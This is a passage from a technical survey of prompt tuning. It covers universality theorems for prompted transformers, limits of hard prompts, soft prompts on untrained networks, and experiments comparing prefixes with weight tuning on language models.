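Other proofs use more general constructions than the table. Wang and colleagues' universality theorem covers Lipschitz functions from sequences to sequences, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proves universality for these functions. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) uses a smaller architecture. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025), it shows that one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions on sequences, the depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

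Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) construct a seven-layer transformer that a prompt can program to imitate other neural networks. Qiu and colleagues (2025) prove that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single, suitably constructed transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The transformer acts as a general-purpose computer, and the prompt is its software. Petrov's constructions for recurrent networks use the same design.

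Theorems about functions on sequences are closer to the coin problem than a one-token lookup is, because a Bayes predictor is a function from histories to probabilities. But if the network's depth has to grow with sequence length, any given network can handle sequences only up to some length.

Hsu and Lai (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. All of these proofs rely on particular weights, and nothing guarantees that training will find or come near them. Abbasi and Hooshmand similarly note that the single-head theorem's proof constructs the model but doesn't test whether optimization could find a suitable prompt.

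### Programs in the embedding

A theorem from 2026 seems to remove the need for special weights. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, show that one transformer can reproduce any other transformer of a given size exactly, on inputs of any length, if its embedding matrix $E$ is free to vary:

$$\mathrm{UT}(XE) = T(X) \quad \text{for every input } X.$$

Here $T$ is the target transformer and $\mathrm{UT}$ is the universal one, whose other weights never change. Both have attention layers but no MLPs. The universal transformer's weights can be a specific arrangement of zeros and ones, but random weights also work with probability 1.

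The drawback is how wide the embedding must be. For a target with $L$ layers, one head per layer, input dimension $d_{\text{in}}$ and head dimension $d$, a width of $(L+1)\max(2d, d_{\text{in}})$ is enough. With 12 layers and both dimensions equal to 64, that is 1,664. With two heads per layer, the formula from Liu and colleagues gives about 1.3 million, because there are 4,096 ways to choose one head from each of the 12 layers and the embedding has to store a separate block of numbers for each. They prove that some exponential growth with depth is unavoidable for any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns, unless each layer has only one head.

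This theorem is about changing $E$, which is a form of weight tuning, and not about prefixes. It helps to explain why training only the embedding and readout was enough for random transformers to perform several algorithmic tasks in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024). Training both was important in those experiments.

### What hard prompts cannot do in any transformer

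Some limits remain even when the weights are constructed. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study whether one transformer can give any desired answers to a fixed set of queries when only the hard prompt varies. They measure success by the log loss on the correct answers. If the answers have a maximum length, such a transformer exists, provided its designer knows the queries. If the answers can be arbitrarily long, for some sets of queries no transformer can achieve a low loss on every set of answers, even if the prompt's length can grow polynomially with the answers' length.

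In the proof sketch, the outputs for two different queries become more alike as the prompt grows. Attention averages over the whole context, so a query of fixed length has less influence on the output after a longer prompt. The prompt can't stay short, because longer answers take more information to specify. If the predictions for two queries become identical but the correct answers start with different tokens, the average loss on that first token is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. For $N$ queries of equal length that end in the same token and have different answers, each longer than its query, the loss after a very long prompt is at least about $\log N$.

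A short prompt's effect on the average loss per token tends to zero as the answer becomes much longer than the prompt. A transformer of this kind therefore cannot exactly copy Genewein and colleagues' program-reading predictor, in which a short code fixes the predictions permanently. If one code selects a coin of bias 0.2 and another a coin of bias 0.8, then on flips from the second coin the losses under the two codes must differ by 0.83 nats per flip, however long the sequence. A fixed transformer could maintain this difference only up to some finite length.

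Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length avoid both weaknesses in some specially constructed transformers, but not all. Earlier work proved that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset, and Yu and colleagues show that hard prompts can do much the same for answers of limited length. The contrast is therefore less sharp than it sounds when they conclude that soft prompts are complete and hard prompts are incomplete.

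They also see no conflict with the proof of Turing completeness, because it uses a specially constructed transformer. This explanation seems incomplete, since their negative theorem covers every transformer with the architecture they define, including specially constructed ones. The difference probably lies in the architecture or in whether the model may write out intermediate steps. Simulating a Turing machine normally takes many such steps, while Yu and colleagues' loss requires the model to produce the answer at once.

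Even when a good hard prompt exists, finding it can be very difficult. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of polynomial length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. This is a worst-case result, because their proof builds a transformer for which finding a prompt amounts to solving a hard logic problem. Finding prompts for ordinary models may be much easier.

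Finding a prompt that works beyond the sample it was tested on also takes data. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and prompts of up to ten tokens, it takes about 90,000 example queries to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a prompt's success rate on the sample is within ten percentage points of its success rate on the whole population. This guarantee covers all such prompts at once, so a particular search may need far fewer examples. The number required for the guarantee still grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and in the worst case this growth is provably unavoidable.

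### Soft prompts for untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also tested untrained networks, using the same LSTM and transformer designs as before but leaving the weights at their random starting values. They tuned six-position prefixes for the two-coin mixture and for the random coin. Only soft prompts worked, and only on the transformer. The prompted transformer came close to the Bayes predictor for both targets over the 50 flips used for tuning, but not on longer sequences. Lengthening the prompt to 25 vectors made no significant difference.

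Adapting to the random coin is a substantial achievement for a network with random weights, because it requires approximating Laplace's rule. Genewein and colleagues conclude that fairly complex prediction algorithms are readily available in an untrained transformer. Tuning the weights still worked better than prompting, and LoRA was especially effective.

The paper doesn't identify the mechanism, but the structure of attention suggests one. Random attention weights may be nearly uniform. The attention layer's output would then be an average over the flips, which contains the share that were heads. The prefix adds a chosen vector to this average, which shifts the input of the random MLP. With 768 adjustable numbers, some shift may make the MLP respond to heads and tails in roughly the right way.

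This explanation would also account for the failure on longer sequences. On the two-coin mixture, the gap between the numbers of heads and tails averages about 30 after 50 flips and 120 after 200. The correct prediction is already close to 0.2 or 0.8 after 50 flips, so it hardly changes after that. But tuning constrains the random MLP's response only on inputs that arise within 50 flips, so the response need not stay flat on later inputs. An update rule that keeps tracking the target would not have this problem.

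Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM. Tuning converged slowly and may not have finished, although Genewein and colleagues doubt that more tuning would have changed the result. The prompts probably had little effect because an untrained LSTM loses earlier inputs. If its gates retain three quarters of each cell's content at every step, less than a millionth of the prefix's contribution is left after 50 flips, and the early flips fade in the same way. A transformer stores the prefix and the flips separately, so later positions can still attend to all of them. After pretraining, the two architectures responded to soft prompts very similarly, presumably because the LSTM had learned to retain its counts.

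### A random attention layer as a kernel estimator

Hsu and Lai's theorem shows more precisely how a prompt can use random weights. Their network has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. It takes $n$ soft-prompt vectors followed by one query vector $x$, and its output should be close to $f(x)$ for a chosen function $f$. The function must be Hölder continuous, which limits how abruptly it can change: $|f(x) - f(x')| \le C\|x-x'\|^\alpha$ for some constant $C$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Its inputs lie on a smooth, bounded surface (a manifold).

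The proof makes the attention layer reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard statistical method from 1964. Given example inputs $x_i$ with observed values $y_i$, this method estimates $f(x)$ as a weighted average of the values, in which nearby examples count for more:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

The bandwidth $h$ determines how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. An attention head also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so it remains to make the weights and values agree. Expanding the square gives

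$$-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2} = -\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x^\top x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every example and cancels in the average. The rest is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. If the embedding adds a coordinate fixed at 1 to the query, the attention score between the query and a prompt vector $p_i$ has the same form. Write $W$ for the frozen matrix that determines the scores, $W_{1:d}$ for its rows that multiply the $d$ coordinates of $x$, $W_{d+1}$ for the row that multiplies the fixed coordinate, and $w_V$ for the frozen vector that reads a value from each prompt vector. The prompt vector must then satisfy

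$$W_{1:d}\,p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad W_{d+1}\,p_i = -\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2} + \beta, \qquad w_V^\top p_i = y_i .$$

These are $d + 2$ linear equations, with one unknown for each dimension of the network's embedding space. If the space has at least $d + 2$ dimensions, random Gaussian weights make the equations solvable with probability 1. The query also attends to itself, which has no counterpart in the estimator. A large $\beta$ makes that contribution negligible by raising the scores of all the prompt vectors equally. In the version of the theorem where the embedding and readout are also random, the equations change slightly but the method is the same.

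Each prompt vector therefore stores the location and value of one example of the target function. Computing the prompt requires access to the network's weights, because a different random network would need different vectors for the same examples.

The number of vectors depends heavily on the dimension of the input manifold, $d_X$. Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls as

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + d_X)} .$$

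For a Lipschitz function ($\alpha = 1$) on the surface of a sphere, halving the error takes four times as many prompt vectors. On a ten-dimensional manifold, it takes 64 times as many. The vectors must also be larger in longer prompts, because longer prompts use a narrower bandwidth, which requires larger scores. On the sphere, the leading term of the bound on their size grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Widening the network reduces this term. In the fully random network, however, it also strengthens the query's attention to itself, so the necessary vectors first shrink and then grow as the width increases.

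Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth function on the sphere with noisy examples. The prompted random network was virtually indistinguishable from the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. In one of their two architectures, prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better than the constructed ones, so the construction doesn't use the vectors as efficiently as possible. In the fully random architecture, gradient descent learned nothing useful, even though the equations supplied a good prompt. They attribute this failure to the very large attention scores that the random weights produce. The negative results on coins and sorting don't rule out that good soft prompts exist there too and tuning failed to find them.

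The theorem does not cover sequences, because its network reads one query and outputs one number. Hsu and Lai list functions on sequences, causal masks, MLPs and deeper networks among the extensions still to be studied. For the two-coin mixture, the correct probability of heads is a smooth function of the number of heads minus the number of tails. A prompt could store points along that curve, which would let the network convert the difference into a probability. Some other part of the system would have to count the flips and pass the difference to the network as its query.

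### What the frozen model has to supply

The sufficient-statistic argument is consistent with all of these results. The state after the prompt describes the target, and the frozen update and readout turn that description into predictions. The description is a program in Genewein and colleagues' first construction, a lookup table in Petrov and colleagues' work, and a set of examples in Hsu and Lai's. In each case, the frozen part works as an interpreter for that kind of description. The prompt can select only targets that the interpreter can express, and can describe them only in as much detail as it has room for.

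Pretraining on ordinary data does not guarantee an interpreter. The Bayes predictor for the random coin must treat TH and HT alike, but a predictor that reads codes must distinguish them. Low loss on that data therefore rules out this kind of code for hard prompts. It does not directly constrain how the network responds to vectors that never occurred in pretraining. A network might respond usefully to some of them by accident, as the untrained transformer did, but the failure on the two-coin mixture after pretraining suggests that this is unreliable.

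Pretraining on text may make models easier to steer with a prompt. Genewein and colleagues regard their constructions as unrelated to how developers currently pretrain frontier models, but they also suggest that a mixture over a large class of programs may describe such models better than a mixture over simple sources. Ordinary text contains recipes followed by results, code followed by its output, and definitions followed by examples that fit them. A model predicts such text better if it can act on the description that came before, so pretraining on text should produce some ability to interpret prompts.

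The universality proofs cannot settle how far this ability extends, because they concern models with other weights. A hard prompt for a language model can state in one sentence that a coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability and that its bias stays fixed throughout. The model would respond optimally if its predictions matched those of the Bayes predictor for this mixture after every flip. But a model could explain how to calculate those predictions when asked and still assign different probabilities to the flips.

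## Evidence from language models

Nobody can calculate the Bayes predictor for a large language model, but researchers can choose a target distribution and measure how close a prefix brings the model to it. The simplest target is a distribution over the next token alone.

### Choosing the next token's distribution

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for five-position prefixes that would make GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B output a target next-token distribution. They optimized hard prompts by replacing one token at a time, using the gradient to choose the replacement, and soft prompts by ordinary gradient descent. They measured error as the KL divergence between the target and the model's output, and kept the lowest value from several starting prefixes, usually five.

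Wang and colleagues built most targets by giving every token in the vocabulary a random score and adjusting the scores until the distribution had a chosen entropy. The chosen entropies ranged from zero, where one token is certain, to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, where all tokens are equally likely. In all four models, soft prompts came close to targets near either end of the range and did worst in the middle, where the output tended to be more spread out than the target. Hard prompts generally had larger errors, and prefixes that combined both kinds improved as the number of soft vectors grew. They plot the errors without tabulating them, so the pattern is easier to read than the size of the errors.

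Pretraining does not explain the pattern, because models with random weights produced a similar curve. Wang and colleagues suspect either the transformer architecture or the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities at the end of the readout. The size of the readout may explain the pattern. The smallest GPT-2 computes scores for 50,257 tokens from a vector of 768 numbers, so it cannot set all the scores independently. If one token has nearly all the probability, only that token's score has to be far above the rest. If the target is nearly uniform, a uniform output is already close to it. But a target with an entropy of 7 nats is as spread out as an even choice among about 1,100 tokens, and 768 numbers cannot reproduce that many unrelated probabilities.

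Some targets in the middle range were easier to match. Wang and colleagues built distributions with "outlier tokens", a few tokens that receive much more probability than the rest. Errors were lower for these targets than for ordinary random targets of the same entropy, especially with a single outlier. With GPT-2's vocabulary and an entropy of 7 nats, a single-outlier target gives one token about 42% of the probability and spreads the remainder almost evenly, which leaves few details to match.

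Distributions produced by language models were also easier to match than random targets. Wang and colleagues gave Llama3.2-1B random sequences of tokens and used its predictions as targets. A prompt that produces each target exactly therefore exists, although it may be longer than the prefix allowed in the search. Predictions from other models were also easier than random targets, even though those models divide text into different tokens. The same was true of predictions whose probabilities the researchers had shuffled among the tokens. Shuffling removes any connection between a token and its probability but keeps the pattern of a few likely tokens and many unlikely ones, so at least part of the advantage comes from that pattern.

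Training still had some effect. In a smaller test, the targets were uniform distributions over 100 nouns, proper nouns, verbs or adjectives. In three pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions had a higher error than the original. The two versions share an architecture, so the difference must come from their weights, either because good prefixes no longer exist or are harder to find.

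### From one prediction to a whole text

A single next-token distribution tests the readout from the model's state after the prefix, but not how the frozen model updates that state with more tokens. Success on the first token can therefore be misleading, as it was for the three coin sources that all start with a probability of 0.5.

Failure on the first token is more informative because, by the chain rule for KL divergence, the error over a whole sequence is at least as large as the error on its first token. If no prefix can produce a given first-token distribution, none can match any target that begins with it. Unlike coins, Wang and colleagues' targets also specify tens of thousands of probabilities at once, so the readout can be the main obstacle in their test. For a mixture of coins, the main obstacle is the update.

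Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, tested whole passages of text. He trained soft prompts for three models from the Pythia family to lower their loss on two text collections. One was the Pile, on which the models were pretrained, and the other was RedPajama v2, a collection of web text. The losses are in nats per token:

| Model size | Pile, no prompt | Pile, 64 vectors | RedPajama, no prompt | RedPajama, 64 vectors |
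|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| 160 million | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| 410 million | 2.64 | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

The soft prompts barely adapted the models to RedPajama. Nordby infers from the remaining gap in loss between the two collections that no accessible prompt of these sizes can fully adapt the models. But RedPajama may be harder to predict, in which case even the best predictor would have a higher loss on it. The experiment did not include a weight-tuned model, which would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable.

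Several prompts made predictions on the Pile slightly worse, which also suggests problems with the search. Nordby expected no gain there because pretraining had already optimized the models for that text, and he attributes the decline to noisy or incomplete training. For the largest model, loss rose by 0.02 nats per token, which would add up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, a large divergence compared with those in the coin experiments.

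### The best prompt for a film review

Film reviews are a more manageable target because one hidden factor, the writer's opinion of the film, influences much of the text. Wenliang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 and a Gemma-3 model with a billion weights on IMDB reviews, so both models could already predict this kind of text well before the test. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more advanced model, to write positive and negative prompts that were one adjective, about five words or about 20 words long. For each prompt, they measured the log loss on positive or negative reviews truncated to between 8 and 512 tokens.

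A prompt counted as optimal if it was among the best when scored on 25,000 reviews of up to 512 tokens. A search using 250 reviews rarely found an optimal prompt, and a search needed about 1,700 reviews to have an even chance. Published methods for optimizing prompts typically use about 200. With samples of 250 to 3,000 reviews, including more of each review made the search less likely to find an optimal prompt.

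The best prompts were mostly short verdicts such as "Fantastic." and "An easy 1 out of 10." On GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. As with coins, the best prompt did not always resemble the text it was meant to make the model predict.

Short prompts may work well here because the target is a mixture of reviews that share an opinion but cover different films. A 20-word prompt will probably also mention a plot or a style of filming, which makes reviews of other films less likely. Wenliang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that praises the animation, which is a poor match for positive reviews of films without animation. The longer prompts did have higher losses on average than single adjectives.

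The search considered only prompts that Gemini had written, so these results concern the difficulty of choosing from a list. They do not show how close any prompt came to the ideal predictor for film reviews, or whether a soft prompt would have done better. If several prompts have nearly the same loss, as they often did for coins, 200 examples might be enough to find a prompt that performs well but too few to draw conclusions from its wording.

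### Prompts with examples of several tasks

A mixture can also come from a prompt that demonstrates several tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set, each example was a country's name followed by its capital, its continent or the name in uppercase. The researchers then added a new country and measured the probability of each possible answer.

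In all four sets of tasks, each of the three models gave substantial probability to the answers for at least two tasks. But the probabilities were unequal, even though each task had the same number of examples. GPT-3.5 gave a much higher probability to naming the capital than to the other tasks in its set, and all three models gave almost no probability to the answers for two tasks that required the last letter of a word.

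A smaller model came closer to weighting two tasks equally. Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters to retrieve one of eight characters from a string. Each training prompt demonstrated only one of the eight retrieval tasks, but when a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples from two tasks, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about one half. When the researchers varied the proportions of examples, the model's probabilities followed those proportions.

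Xiong and colleagues present their results as support for a Bayesian account in which the model averages over possible tasks. But each prompt in the small model's training data used a single task. An ideal predictor for such data would have to treat a mixed prompt as impossible, or as one task with some errors. Suppose it considered only two tasks and expected 1% of a prompt's examples to follow the wrong one. After 11 examples of one task and nine of the other, the odds would be about 9,800 to 1 in favour of the first. The small model's probabilities look more like those of a predictor that expects the task to be redrawn before each example.

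Suppose a prompt contains 20 examples of each of two tasks, followed by an answer from the first task. If the model follows the proportions, as if choosing a new coin before every flip, it should give the first task a probability of 21/41, or 51%, on the next question. If it predicts that one task will persist after the prompt, as in the two-coin mixture, where the coin is chosen once, it should give the first task a probability close to 1. These experiments measured the answer to a single question, so they do not show which of the two happens. Measuring the probabilities again after the model's own answer would show this.

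### Soft prompts, stored states and weight tuning

A recent comparison on mathematics is even more favourable to soft prompts than the results that Lester and colleagues reported in 2021. Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on one problem at a time. The model wrote eight solutions, and the training rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. After ten training steps, the researchers tested the prompt on a whole set of problems. They did the same with LoRA and with training of all the weights, and reported the best result for each method as a percentage of problems solved:

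| Model and test | Untrained baseline | Soft prompt | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME24 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC23 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME24 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

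The baseline is the original model without this extra training. The soft prompt beat LoRA in five of the six comparisons, although it had only about 80,000 trained parameters and LoRA had at least 40 million. It also matched or beat a version of the model with all its weights trained on the full set of problems and correct answers, except on MATH500 with Llama.

Three of the soft prompt's five wins over LoRA are differences of about one problem each, on AMC23 (40 problems) or AIME24 (30 problems). Dorovatas and colleagues also chose each method's best result by its test score, which favours methods whose results vary widely from one training problem to the next. The soft prompt's clearest advantage is on MATH500 with Qwen, where it solved about 24 more problems than LoRA.

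The individual prompts were also somewhat specialized, with different prompts helping on partly different problems. Dorovatas and colleagues found that when the five best prompts for AMC23 changed whether an answer was right, about 20% of the changes were from right to wrong.

A second test compared soft prompts with a stored state. The problems arrived one at a time, and the model could reuse what it had saved from earlier ones. One method saved the keys and values from earlier solutions without training them. With Llama, this method solved 44% of MATH500, slightly less than with no memory, while soft prompts solved 51.4%. With Qwen, it solved 16.7% of AIME24, against at most 13% for soft prompts, but it did much worse than soft prompts on AMC23. The soft-prompt method also used a separate model to choose between the prompted and unprompted answers when they disagreed, which may explain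 part of its higher scores.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a vector and adds it to a few prompt tokens at one layer, with no further change while the model writes its answer. The vector works mainly by altering the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can bring a given concept into its answer while still following the instruction, this method outperformed adding vectors at every token. Bao and colleagues report that the effect can persist over contexts of about 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B.

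Kang and colleagues found the opposite for Mamba, where adding a constant at every readout worked better than training only the initial state. The tests measure different things. Repeated changes can push a concept into the answer more strongly but can also damage the writing, and AxBench penalizes an answer that ignores the instruction. Keeping an answer on one concept is also more like predicting a single coin than a mixture, because the target does not change with later tokens.

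### What these successes mean for the theory

Accuracy on a mathematics test depends only on the final answers, so a model can solve more problems without coming any closer to a particular distribution over solutions. Prefixes that match or beat weight tuning on such a test therefore don't contradict the claim that weight tuning can do more.

The models also had relevant skills before the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math had specialized training in mathematics, so a soft prompt may only have made it use that training more reliably. That would be closer to selecting a single task from the pretraining distribution, which worked for coins, than to producing a new mixture.

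Limited data matters too. The theory concerns the best possible prefix and weights, but ten training steps on one problem are unlikely to find either. Dorovatas and colleagues suggest that training all the weights did poorly because the model had far too many parameters for so little training. Freezing the weights can help when there is little data to train them on.

A more serious challenge would be a soft prompt that matched weight tuning in log loss on long sequences from a mixture like the two-coin one. This would show that pretraining on text produces update rules that a prefix can adapt more widely than those of the small coin predictors. It would not refute the sufficient-statistic argument, which applies to any frozen model.

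### What a failed soft prompt shows

Nordby proposes soft prompts as a way to measure how easily a model can perform a task. His measure is the smallest number of trained vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen level:

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{n : L(M, D, n) \le T\}$$

Here $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with a prompt of $n$ vectors, and $T$ is the chosen level. Four vectors were enough to make each of the three Pythia models repeat a single token almost perfectly. For chess, the loss of the 160-million-weight model was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors. Nordby suggests that if no number of vectors is enough to reach $T$, the model may not support the behaviour through its input.

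The measure requires the search to find the best prompt of each length, and there are signs that it did not. On a task that involved finding a path across a small grid, the 410-million-weight model had a loss of 0.54 with 16 vectors but 0.59 with 64. With 16 vectors, the same model had a lower loss when repeating a string of nine tokens (0.56) than when repeating one of five (1.40). Nordby reports that he lacked the computing power to finish training most of his prompts.

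A failure can therefore have several causes, which call for different checks:

| Possible cause | A useful check |
|---|---|
| The search missed a good prefix | Generate a target with a random soft prompt, then see whether the search can match it |
| The prefix was too short or too restricted | Add vectors, or train keys and values at every layer |
| The frozen update or readout cannot produce the target | See whether a small change to the weights succeeds with the same data |

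In the first check, a good prefix exists by construction, so any remaining error comes from the search. Wang and colleagues ran something close to this check with targets from Llama3.2-1B, though for a different purpose. If LoRA succeeds in the last check, the data are adequate and the architecture can represent the target. That would not prove that every prefix must fail, since training may find good weights more easily than good prefixes.

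A model might fail to give a correct answer immediately but succeed if it can write out intermediate steps. A soft prompt trained only on final answers could fail to elicit these steps, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

### What a successful soft prompt shows

Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA for measuring capabilities because changing the weights could add abilities that the original model lacked. But a soft prompt can also add information. One of Nordby's prompts made the 410-million-weight model repeat the phrase "the great and terrible meowster jones" after unrelated text. The model already had a general ability to repeat patterns, but the prompt must have supplied the phrase.

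The division is harder to see when the task is a familiar one. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used layer-wise prefixes to find out what GPT-2 had learned about grammar and meaning. They trained a prefix for each of five tasks, such as naming the part of speech of a word, and repeated the tests on a GPT-2 with random weights. They also report the score from always giving the most common answer:

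| Task | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Type of phrase | 86.7% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Role in the sentence | 85.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Same person or thing | 90.5% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

On the random model, the prefixes learned to do little more than give the most common answer. A small neural network trained on the random model's internal vectors identified the part of speech 47.9% of the time, so it could learn more of the task by itself. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefixes learn little by themselves and that the pretrained model encodes the linguistic information.

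Another control in the same paper weakens this conclusion. Li and colleagues gave each distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Pretraining cannot have taught GPT-2 these assignments, yet the prefix reached 74.5% accuracy on the pretrained model, compared with only 7.7% on the random model.

The prefix must have carried much of the made-up mapping. It had plenty of room, with about 3.7 million numbers (200 positions in each of 12 layers, with a key and a value of 768 numbers each). The random-model control shows that the pretrained weights were also necessary, presumably because they provide a reliable way to recognize words and look up information about them. Pretraining may have contributed this general ability rather than knowledge of the particular task.

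Li and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix may itself learn part of the task. Accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher with the real parts of speech than with the random ones, which suggests that GPT-2 contributed grammatical knowledge. Testing on words absent from the prefix's training data would be stricter, because a stored list of words and labels would not cover them, while a model with grammatical knowledge could still infer their parts of speech from the sentence.

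A random model sometimes succeeds, as the untrained transformer did in the coin experiments. An evaluator who sees this has reason to suspect that the prefix and the architecture are enough for the task without pretraining.

A lower loss can also be a poor sign of the skill an evaluator wants to measure. A soft prompt of 1,024 vectors reduced the 160-million-weight Pythia model's loss on chess games from 2.40 to 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the prompt mainly taught it surface features, such as how to write a move. Testing whether the model can play chess would require checking its moves.
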